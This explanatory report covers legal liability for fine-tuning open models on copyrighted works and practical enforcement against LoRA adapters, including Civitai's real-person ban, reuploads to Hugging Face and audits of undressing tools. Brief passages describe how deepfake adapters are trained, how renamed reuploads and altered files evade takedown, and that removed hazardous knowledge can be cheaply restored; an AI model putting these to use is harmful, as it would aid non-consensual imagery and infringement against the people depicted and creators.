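The person who fine-tunes an open model on copyrighted works faces the greatest risk of liability, because they copy the works and choose them for what they express. A developer that trained the base model on permissively licensed data has copied none of those works. Since March 2026, US courts can hold such a developer liable for contributing to other people's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered something tailored to it. The liability of fine-tuning services and hosting sites is less clear, and two Chinese courts have reached opposite results on the liability of platforms that hosted user-made adapters.

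### Why a small, targeted dataset weakens a fair use defence

The four fair use factors are the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. The best-known rulings on AI training concern companies that used enormous collections. In June 2025, two federal judges in California, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, considered language models trained on books. Both found the training highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books, and held that it was fair use on the facts before them.

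OpenAI (2026) relies on these rulings in a motion asking a New York court to rule without a trial in a case brought by book authors. Much of its argument depends on the scale of the training data. The company says it wanted statistical patterns across billions of works, and that any one author's book was "an infinitesimal portion" of the data. It defends copying whole books by saying that pretraining needs hundreds of billions of words or more. It also quotes Judge Alsup's remark that, because Anthropic reasonably needed so many works, using any one of them was "about as reasonable as the next".

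Somebody who fine-tunes a model to imitate Haruki Murakami can't make this argument, because his books are the whole dataset and another novelist's books wouldn't serve the purpose. The fine-tuner could instead argue that they only want his style, which copyright doesn't protect, and that they have to copy the text to capture it. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. OpenAI also cites the Google Books ruling, which allowed a service that drew information about language and literary style from scanned books.

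In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejects the comparison with software when the trained model produces expressive works similar to the originals. The Office ranks kinds of training by how transformative they are. Training for research, or for a closed system that does something like content moderation, is the most transformative. Training a general model on a large and diverse dataset will often be transformative. The Office finds it hard to see training as transformative when someone further trains an existing image model on pictures from a popular animated series so that it can generate the characters, unless the purpose is to comment on or parody the series.

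Models that make new works for the same audience as the originals fall in between, and the Office calls these "at best, modestly transformative". The Mengert model probably belongs in this group, since most of its pictures didn't copy any single picture of hers but could serve the same purpose. The report doesn't bind courts, but judges can treat it as persuasive, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office releases long awaited report on generative AI training*.

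Limits on a model's output also count in a defendant's favour. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs' experts could get no more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of Meta's models, given the precautions Meta had built in. OpenAI also cites its filters, and says its expert found text from the plaintiffs' books in only about 14 of 20 million ChatGPT conversations (0.00007%). Someone who publishes a fine-tuned open model has no such filters to cite.

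### Market harm, and a ruling about a direct competitor

The two California judges disagreed about market harm. Judge Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of those works copied the authors' text. He ruled for Meta because the authors "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record", as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal courts issue first key rulings on fair use defense*. He also criticised Judge Alsup for brushing aside market harm, the most important of the four fair use factors.

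In the New York case, the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs rely on Chhabria's reasoning. OpenAI replies that copyright law does not recognise competition from new, non-infringing works as a harm. If courts side with the plaintiffs, their argument will apply even more strongly to fine-tuning on one author than to pretraining. A model fine-tuned on Murakami competes mainly with him rather than a little with every novelist, and his sales are easier to examine than the whole market for fiction. A hobbyist could answer that a model with a few dozen users has cost Murakami nothing. But courts also ask what would happen to the market if many people did the same, and the low cost of fine-tuning makes that more likely.

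The US appeals court ruling closest to this question is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, from September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS, a startup, built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). The court held that the use wasn't fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

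A fine-tuner who sells imitations of one illustrator is in much the same position as ROSS. However, the court stressed that the ROSS case was not about generative AI, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test how far the court's reasoning extends. Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI in the New York litigation, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) to both the fair use ruling and the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

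The law firm Reed Smith concludes that unlicensed fine-tuning on specialised data is unlikely to be fair use. It bases this prediction on the reasoning in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although both decisions found pretraining to be fair use. The firm was discussing data such as clinical guidelines and insurance claims, whose value depends on few people having it. Published novels are easy to get, which weakens the comparison. But they are more creative than insurance records, and courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones.

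### Where the copies came from, and what they could cost

A fine-tuner can be liable for how they obtained the works, separately from how they used them. Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries apart from its training, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Judge Chhabria thought the purpose of the training should decide whether Meta's downloads were fair. A fine-tuner whose training isn't transformative loses under either approach. Buying the books avoids the piracy problem, but the training itself must still be fair use.

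Giving a fine-tuned model away may not do much to protect its developer from liability. The U.S. Copyright Office considers whether a use is commercial, and accepts that publishing weights for free can be noncommercial. But it also counts it against developers if they profit from a work without paying the customary price. The Authors Guild cites the *Napster* ruling on music sharing, in which the court didn't excuse people who got free copies of songs they would ordinarily have had to buy.

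Potential damages can far exceed the cost of fine-tuning. Under US law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). For 32 illustrations, the number in the Mengert model's training set, the ordinary range is $24,000 to $960,000. For a library of 190,000 books, the minimum is $142.5 million, whereas a training run on them costs one or two thousand dollars. These totals apply only if the owners registered every work in time and the court counts each one separately. Many independent illustrators don't register their drawings, so the threat of such damages comes mostly from publishers and studios.

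The New York litigation, *In re OpenAI*, is unlikely to settle whether fine-tuners are liable. The authors' claims concern seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI defends only their pretraining. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. The US government is among those that support fair use for training, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) explains that by November 24 both sides had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date. If OpenAI wins because its dataset was so large, the ruling could make fair use harder to argue for people who train on a few chosen works.

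### Japan's test for training aimed at one creator

Japanese guidance deals with targeted fine-tuning more directly. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows people to copy works for purposes such as data analysis, as long as they don't aim to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings the works express. The exception covers most AI training. In March 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on how the exception applies to generative AI, including additional training on a small set of works.

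According to the guidance, the exception doesn't apply if the trainer intends the model to output protected expression from the training works, even if the trainer also has other purposes. It can still apply if the trainer is aiming only at a creator's style, because style counts as an idea. The guidance also covers small groups of works by one person, which may share protected expression, such as a recurring character, as well as style. If the trainer wants the model to reproduce that expression, the exception doesn't cover the training.

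An adapter meant to draw Elsa would therefore fall outside the exception, while one meant to imitate a painter's brushwork could fall within it. The same 30 pictures could be used to train either, so a court would need other evidence of what the trainer intended, such as the captions, the adapter's name and the sample images posted with it. The guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts. The exception doesn't apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, so even a trainer who intended to imitate only a style may not be protected.

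### Do the weights contain copies?

If a model's weights contain memorised works, sites that host the model and people who later use it could be liable for copying, even if they had no part in the training. US judges have disagreed in early-stage rulings. In 2023, the judge in *Kadrey* called it "nonsensical" to claim that Meta's models were themselves infringing adaptations. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another judge allowed a claim to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model.

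The U.S. Copyright Office thinks both rulings can be right, because its test is whether the model has memorised enough of a work, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* hadn't alleged that the models could output copies of their books. The Office doesn't think it matters that nobody can see the work by looking at the model's numbers. A JPEG file also stores a photograph as numbers, and the law requires only that a machine can turn them back into the work.

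Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside the UK, and argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

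A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which licenses music rights in Germany. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was itself a reproduction. It also held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this storage, because a lasting copy in the model goes beyond what analysing the text requires.

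The GEMA and Getty decisions conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show that the models output the lyrics. Getty's argument was about how Stability AI had made the weights, and didn't require anyone to be able to retrieve a particular photograph from them. A model might contain copies of nine songs without containing a copy of any of a million photographs. The courts still seem to differ on what counts as storage, since the Munich court was more willing to treat patterns in the weights as a copy.

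OpenAI could still appeal the Munich ruling when the court issued it. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If that court finds that a model can be an infringing copy because of how someone trained it, a style adapter trained on unlicensed pictures could be unlawful to import into the UK even if it never reproduces any of them.

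In a related case about a model's answers rather than its weights, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

Under the Copyright Office's test, an adapter that reliably draws Elsa probably contains protected expression, while one that only changes the brushwork probably doesn't. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but that may not protect its publisher, because the law allows for copies that need a machine to display the work, and the base model could count as part of that machine. The question is harder if the base model could already draw a rough SpongeBob and the adapter made him more accurate. Each file would then hold some of what is needed to draw him, and it may be impossible to say which contains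 the copy.

### Can two companies shield each other by dividing the work?

Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, point out that one firm often pretrains a model and another fine-tunes it, and argue that this can protect both from liability. Legal analysis of AI training often assumes that a single company trains a model and decides what to use it for. In their example, one company pretrains a music model on a huge collection of recordings, including Ariana Grande's songs. The model only turns songs into lists of numbers. A second company fine-tunes it to complete melodies, using a small set of public-domain examples. The finished system then produces a melody very similar to Grande's "Thank U, Next".

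If one company had done all this, it could plausibly be liable, because it would have used her music to build a product that competes with her. When the work is divided, the first company can say that it only analysed music in general, which is the easiest stage to defend even though it is the only one that used copyrighted music. The second company can say that it never used her songs, and its staff may never have heard them.

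A permissive base model reverses this situation, because its developer used no unlicensed works and the fine-tuner copied them deliberately. Dividing the work between them protects the developer even better than in the Grande example, but does not protect the fine-tuner at all. The closest real parallel to the Grande example is the experiment in which models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced passages by Margaret Atwood.

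The legal protection in the Grande example may also be weaker than it looks. If the first company's weights had memorised the song, the second company copied it when it copied the weights, and under US law a company can infringe without knowing that it is copying. The U.S. Copyright Office also wants courts to consider the financial ties between organisations that divide up the work. Some commenters described to the Office what they call data laundering, in which a company funds a nonprofit to build a dataset or model and then uses the result commercially.

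Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose that developers of general-purpose models should owe authors a duty of care. Developers would monitor what their models learn from authors' works during training and test how later uses could affect those authors. They suggest that courts could build this duty into fair use and into secondary liability (responsibility for someone else's infringement). A developer of open weights could do the testing before release but would have little control afterwards. In the United States, a 2026 Supreme Court decision has since made secondary liability much less promising for this purpose.

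### From video recorders to *Cox v. Sony*

Contributory liability for copyright infringement in the United States comes from court decisions, not from the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service traces the current rule through three Supreme Court cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios tried to hold Sony liable for copying by people who recorded television programmes on its Betamax video recorder. The Court refused because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch it later.

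*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned software for exchanging files directly between users. It too had lawful uses, but most people used it to share copyrighted music and films. The company had encouraged this, for example by advertising to users of Napster, a service already known for music piracy. The Court held the company liable for inducing infringement. Lower courts had also held companies liable on a third basis, for knowing about an infringement and contributing materially to it.

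The Court rejected this third basis on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. A jury had awarded $1 billion. All nine justices agreed to overturn the verdict, and seven joined an opinion limiting contributory liability to cases where a company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Under that opinion, knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other grounds, such as aiding and abetting.

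This rule protects the developer of a general-purpose base model well. The model has substantial lawful uses, such as translation, programming and generating pictures of users' own pets, so the developer isn't liable merely for knowing that somebody will fine-tune it on Disney films. The developer could lose this protection by promoting that kind of fine-tuning, for instance by showing people in a release announcement how to add their favourite cartoon characters.

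*Cox* doesn't protect a developer from claims about its own copying. If the base weights contain memorised novels, a developer that publishes the weights may itself be distributing copies, regardless of how anyone uses the model later. Pretraining on permissively licensed data can't stop others from fine-tuning the model on copyrighted works, but it removes most of the basis for a direct claim against the developer and leaves copyright owners with a contributory claim that they will rarely win.

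A fine-tuning service such as Tinker also has many lawful uses, so it should be safe from contributory liability unless it advertises itself as a way to copy particular artists. But unlike a developer who publishes weights, the service runs the training on its own computers, so a copyright owner could argue that it makes the copies itself. The service would probably rely on rulings by some US courts that the customer makes the copies when the customer chooses the material and an automatic system does the rest.

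An owner could also claim vicarious liability, a separate rule that *Cox* left in place. It applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the person responsible. The appeals court had cleared Cox on this point because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A fine-tuning service earns more from every extra run and can inspect the data, so its position is weaker than Cox's. But it charges the same for a million tokens of Murakami as for a million tokens of customer emails, which suggests that it profits from the computing and not from the infringement. A developer who has published weights faces much less risk of vicarious liability, since it can't supervise people who run the model on their own machines.

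Publishing an adapter named after a character comes closest to what can still create liability under *Cox*. An adapter called "Elsa" is made to draw Elsa, and users can see that from its name. The copyright owner could argue that the adapter is tailored to infringement and that its publisher encouraged infringement. The publisher could point to lawful uses, such as parody, but these would have to be substantial. If the publisher also trained the adapter, the owner can sue them directly for copying the training pictures, a claim *Cox* doesn't affect.

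Contributory liability is harder to establish for a style adapter named after an artist, because it requires someone else to have infringed, and most pictures in an artist's general style don't infringe. The name may offend the artist and mislead buyers, but it doesn't make lawful pictures unlawful. As with the Mengert model, the artist would have a better copyright claim over the copies made for training.

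### Why one Chinese platform was liable and another wasn't

Chinese law is stricter on platforms than *Cox*. A platform shares liability if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing and didn't take the necessary measures. Two courts have applied this rule to LoRA adapters that users trained and shared.

The first case, decided in Hangzhou in 2024, concerned Ultraman, the hero of a long-running Japanese television franchise. Users of an AI image platform had trained adapters on pictures of him and shared them so that others could generate new pictures. The company with rights to the character in China sued the platform. The court found that the platform had helped its users infringe, though the platform itself hadn't copied Ultraman. It considered how famous Ultraman is, how easy the infringing material was to notice on the site, and that the platform made money from the service.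 It ordered the platform to pay RMB 30,000 (about $4,000).

In November 2025, a Shanghai court decided a similar case about Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user had trained an adapter on pictures of her and published it on a platform. This time the court ordered the user to pay RMB 50,000, or about $7,000, and did not hold the platform liable.

The technology was much the same in both cases, so the results probably differed because of how much each platform had reason to know. Staff in Hangzhou could hardly have missed that users were making Ultraman, and should have acted without waiting for a complaint. The Shanghai case involved one user's adapter of a less widely known character, which is much easier to overlook. The person who trained that adapter was also a defendant, so the court could award damages against them, whereas the owner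 in Hangzhou had sued only the platform.

In the United States, the Hangzhou platform would probably have had a good defence to contributory liability, unless the copyright owner could show that the platform had promoted the Ultraman adapters. If that defence succeeded, the owner would have to identify and sue the individual users.

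## Where can fine-tuned models be stopped in practice?

Suing the makers and users of adapters one at a time is slow, so rights owners and regulators also look for places where an adapter can be stopped for everyone. The most practical place is the hosting site, because people who want others to find an adapter have to publish it and describe what it does. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after payment companies pressured it in 2025. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Most of the evidence concerns sexual images of real people, not copyright, but the same sites host both kinds of adapter.

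### Training at home or on a rented machine

Training an adapter to imitate a face takes about as little work as training one to imitate a style. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) put the minimum at about 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and 15 minutes, though some of the most popular models used around 200 pictures. They took these figures from model descriptions, a guide on Civitai and online tutorials, and didn't train any adapters themselves.

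Nobody else can see fine-tuning that happens on a private computer. The hosting site can record who downloads the base model, but it can't tell which of them will fine-tune it on images of a classmate or a Disney film. Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of the study.

The law usually applies only once the images are shared. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) explains that a 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make fake sexual images of someone and then make them public. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that, as penalties for sharing grow, some users are learning to make such images in private.

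A company that rents out a bare GPU can tell little more than that the machine is busy, unless it searches its customers' files. A fine-tuning service such as Tinker holds the training data, so it could check a small set of pictures quickly and cheaply. Software could recognise Elsa or a film star, but it couldn't tell whether the customer works for Disney or whether an unknown woman in the pictures has agreed to their use. A check of text can also miss infringement, as the experiment with Virginia Woolf's novels showed. Searching would also hurt business, because many customers upload confidential data and would object.

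Companies that run finished models can see prompts and images, and some filter them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a filter that Haidra, a network of volunteers' computers, uses to block abusive requests. But a customer can switch suppliers. OctoML, which supplied computing for Civitai's image generator, began blocking sexual images. Civitai soon told users that it had found another potential supplier and that the feature "could be back as soon as tomorrow" (404 Media, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*).

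Developers of base models also have limited control over how their models are used. In July 2025, Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit images. In response, Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its own generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), but the copies on people's computers kept working.

### What the hosting sites hold

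Before the ban, Civitai hosted many models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four fifths of the models were LoRA adapters. Some imitated people who weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user may account for several downloads, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with each copy.

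The researchers also examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on both sites, leaving out rarely used ones, and labelled by hand those that imitated a real person. About 96% of these imitated a woman. The table shows how many they found on each site.

| Base model | Models of real people on Hugging Face | Models of real people on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
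| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Civitai figures cover only LoRA adapters. Even so, Civitai clearly held most of these models, and a few people had made a large share of them. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Banning the most active uploaders would therefore have slowed the supply with little disruption to the site.

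Hawkins and colleagues say in their abstract the models violated the sites' terms, but their closer reading of those terms is less clear-cut. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its pages but did not ban models that could produce them, so an uploader who posted only non-sexual sample pictures broke no rule. Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors.

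Wagner and Cetinic collected data on 231,252 Civitai models and 40.6 million images. They found 33,804 adapters for real people, or 15% of all adapters, from a field in Civitai's records that marks such models. Civitai could have used the same field to find them.

Some uploaders disguise names by replacing letters with similar-looking numbers, but the adapter file can still show what it was trained on, because training software often saves the captions of the training pictures inside it. Among the 40,000 most downloaded items, Wagner and Cetinic found enough caption data in about 11,000 to work out which captioning program the trainer had used. A hosting site could search those captions for a character's name without generating any pictures. But an uploader can delete the captions, and a caption such as "1girl, red dress" doesn't identify anybody.

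If the captions are missing, a site could test a model by generating sample pictures, but testing for child abuse material this way would mean producing illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to use a model's weights and internal behaviour to infer what it was fine-tuned on, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

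Neither hosting study counts adapters for copyrighted characters or named artists. Wagner and Cetinic come closest by mapping the tags uploaders used. About 30% of models had the tag "anime", and the busiest group of tags linked characters with franchises such as Dragon Ball, One Piece and Gundam. If the 30% holds for the whole collection, it contains nearly 70,000 anime models. But many may only imitate a general drawing style or depict characters the uploader invented, so the number that could infringe copyright is unknown.

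### Why Civitai banned models of real people

Wagner and Cetinic report that in spring 2025, after payment companies complained, Civitai removed the "celebrity" tag from some models and stopped showing pictures of real people between pornographic ones, but left the adapters online. Its card processor then stopped serving the site altogether, and payments ended on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

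Civitai announced on May 22 in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also gave new AI regulation in the United States and Europe as a reason. The timing makes this plausible, since the US Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025. The Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But it covers published images, not models, and it gave websites a year to set up a removal process, so it doesn't explain a one-week deadline. The payment explanation is stronger because Civitai had actually lost its card payments, although it also had a motive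 to blame payment companies in front of angry users.

Payment companies can act with little effort because they don't need to inspect any models. They threaten to stop serving a site, and the site has to decide what to remove. The result is crude, since Civitai's ban covered harmless pictures too. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media points out people might want to use to mock him.

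The same pressure reached Tensor.Art, a rival site to which many Civitai users had moved their models. In July 2025, it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai continued to allow sexual content that didn't depict real people. According to its own announcement, the company built a separate safe-for-work version of the site, where users could again pay by card through the processor Stripe. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, a guide to alternatives, says the company moved all mature content to a second address, civitai.red, in April 2026. Legislation had a more direct effect in the United Kingdom, where Civitai became unavailable because of the Online Safety Act.

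None of this did much for copyright owners, because Civitai's ban covered only real people and didn't affect adapters for cartoon characters or artists' styles. Payment companies could presumably apply the same pressure over copyright, but the site would find it harder to decide what to remove. A model of a real person is usually easy to recognise from its name, whereas a character adapter may be licensed, be a parody, or depict an early version of a character that is now in the public domain.

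### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them. Volunteers used that time to save other people's models too. They organised on the chat service Discord and used software to copy models to Hugging Face in batches. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website listed the original names, with sample pictures and links to the copies.

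404 Media found the 5,000 models by looking up Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models on that website. The copies amount to roughly a tenth of the deleted models, though there may be more copies that the volunteers hadn't listed. The other deleted models may survive on people's own drives, where strangers can't easily find them.

People still make new celebrity models. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) found 156 LoRA adapters imitating 141 female celebrities in comments on 4chan over 165 days from June to November 2025. That is about one a day, compared with almost 2,400 celebrity models uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, or nearly 80 a day. The comparison is loose, because 4chan is only one forum and nobody can count what people share in private groups. But it suggests that the ban made such adapters considerably harder to find, even if it didn't make them harder to train.

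Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies of the deleted models with little effort. Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and Wagner and Cetinic's list included the deleted models' hashes. Checking uploads against that list would have caught any unchanged file, even if it had been renamed. An uploader could evade the check by altering the file slightly, but would have to do this for every model, and people who searched the volunteers' website by the old hash might no longer find the altered copy.

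Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about the copies. When Transformer reported particular models to the company that July for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some but not all of them. Its rules may have been part of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", but 404 Media reported that by July 2025 the policy didn't explicitly forbid models of real people. Hugging Face may have dropped its broader rule shortly before Civitai adopted one.

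### What Hugging Face can see

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the European nonprofit AI Forensics, audited popular Spaces in June 2026. They had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. It found checks on the output in 3% of them, and none that checked prompts or uploaded pictures. This method could miss safeguards built into the models. But when the researchers asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, seven did.

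Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those asked the tool to undress or sexualise someone in the picture. About 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. They call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. But it could also overstate the sexual share of requests in ordinary use, since people who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and people refused by Gemini or ChatGPT may have come looking for an alternative.

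Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. These tools work from a single photograph and a written instruction, so the user doesn't need an adapter for the victim. Deleting adapters therefore does little to protect people who aren't famous, at least against this kind of abuse.

Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan questioned this in a July 2026 letter, asking whether the company had ever tried (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026).

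A week later, AI Forensics tested a different approach, described on the web page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The prototype automatically runs Spaces to find out which ones can produce such images. A platform could test each Space this way occasionally instead of watching every request, so the approach would be feasible even if Hugging Face is right about filtering. Hugging Face already has a partner that scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

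Regulators have got further with child abuse material than with other content. In late 2025, after warnings from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the company learns of a breach, it must enforce the rule or could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The duty doesn't cover copyright or sexual deepfakes of adults.

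In June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent. It was due to apply from December 2, once the Council of the EU had formally adopted it. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards. That could include many Spaces, despite the objection, relayed by Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, that a ban on apps misses the tools on hosting sites. It's less clear whether a downloadable adapter counts as a system. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's commissioner for children has referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities.

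Copyright owners have to find adapters themselves. Hugging Face's policy, archived in August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, gives an address for takedown notices. If the uploader sends a valid objection, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. Sending a notice costs little, but preparing a lawsuit over one free adapter in that time costs far more than making the adapter did. An owner who wins still has to start again when someone uploads a copy. After *Cox*, owners also have little leverage over the site itself in the United States, though they have more in China.

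### Where people post or sell the pictures

Sites where people post or sell pictures can see the pictures but usually not the adapters that made them. They can still act on a picture without knowing how someone made it, even if it came from an adapter trained at home. But by then the picture exists, and its maker can post it elsewhere.

Rules on intimate images are now fairly strict. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), for example, commits the subscription site to removing such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request and to taking reasonable steps against copies. But the person pictured still has to find and report the image. When Meta left an AI-generated sexualised impersonation online, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ordered its removal and recommended letting trusted friends and relatives report such content for the victim.

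StopNCII, a free service that Wagner and Cetinic describe, lets people hash their intimate images so that participating sites can block them. This works well against a photograph that someone keeps reposting, but it is less useful against an adapter, which can produce a new picture with a new hash every few seconds.

A marketplace can also go further than copyright law. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, which covers AI-generated work on its stock-image service, bars contributors from naming artists, real people or fictional characters in titles, keywords or prompts. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of". Adobe can search titles and keywords automatically, but it can't be sure which prompt or adapter a contributor used, so a picture in Hollie Mengert's style with a neutral title could easily get through. The rule does stop sellers from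 using her name to attract buyers, which may matter more to an illustrator's income than the existence of similar pictures.

### Changing the pictures before anyone trains on them

Artists can also try to make their pictures useless for training. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from researchers at the University of Chicago, make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The programs exploit how models such as Stable Diffusion first compress each training picture into a smaller set of numbers that represent its visual features.

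Glaze looks for changes that people barely notice but that move those numbers towards another style. The numbers for a charcoal portrait might then be closer to those for an abstract oil painting, and a model fine-tuned on a set of such portraits will learn the wrong style. Nightshade is aimed mainly at developers who collect pictures in bulk. It moves the numbers towards a different subject, so that a picture captioned "dog" has numbers like those for a cat. If enough of these pictures get into the training data, the model may draw cats when people ask for dogs.

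Wagner and Cetinic note that researchers have found such tools unreliable, especially against newer models and LoRA training. The tools' makers reply that they never promised permanent protection and that making unlicensed training more expensive is still worthwhile. The tools also can't protect pictures that are already online in their original form, and an illustrator like Mengert would need her clients to apply them to the pictures they own. Wagner and Cetinic suggest that social media sites could offer this protection as an option when someone uploads a picture. This would spare artists the work but would depend on the sites' willingness to keep the protection updated.

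## Does leaving material out of training prevent other kinds of misuse?

Data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of a model's training data, protects against some kinds of misuse better than it protects an artist's style. Language models trained without text on dangerous biology withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with other safeguards, but someone who already had suitable text could probably have restored the missing knowledge for under $100. Filtering was less effective against hacking. Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the later training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still solved 81% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

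### What makes missing material easy or hard to restore

Four things mostly decide how easily a fine-tuner can put back what a developer left out:

1. How much material it takes. A style runs through every picture an artist makes, so a few examples show most of it. A scientific field consists of thousands of separate facts and methods, and each document covers only a few of them.
2. How easy the material is to get. Anyone can save an illustrator's portfolio from the web. Specialist material may be scattered across journals or known only to people who have done the work, and an outsider may not recognise which documents matter.
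3. How much related knowledge the base model already has. Blank Canvas had never seen a painting, but its photographs had taught it about colour, edges and texture. A model that lacks the groundwork of a subject has to learn that as well.
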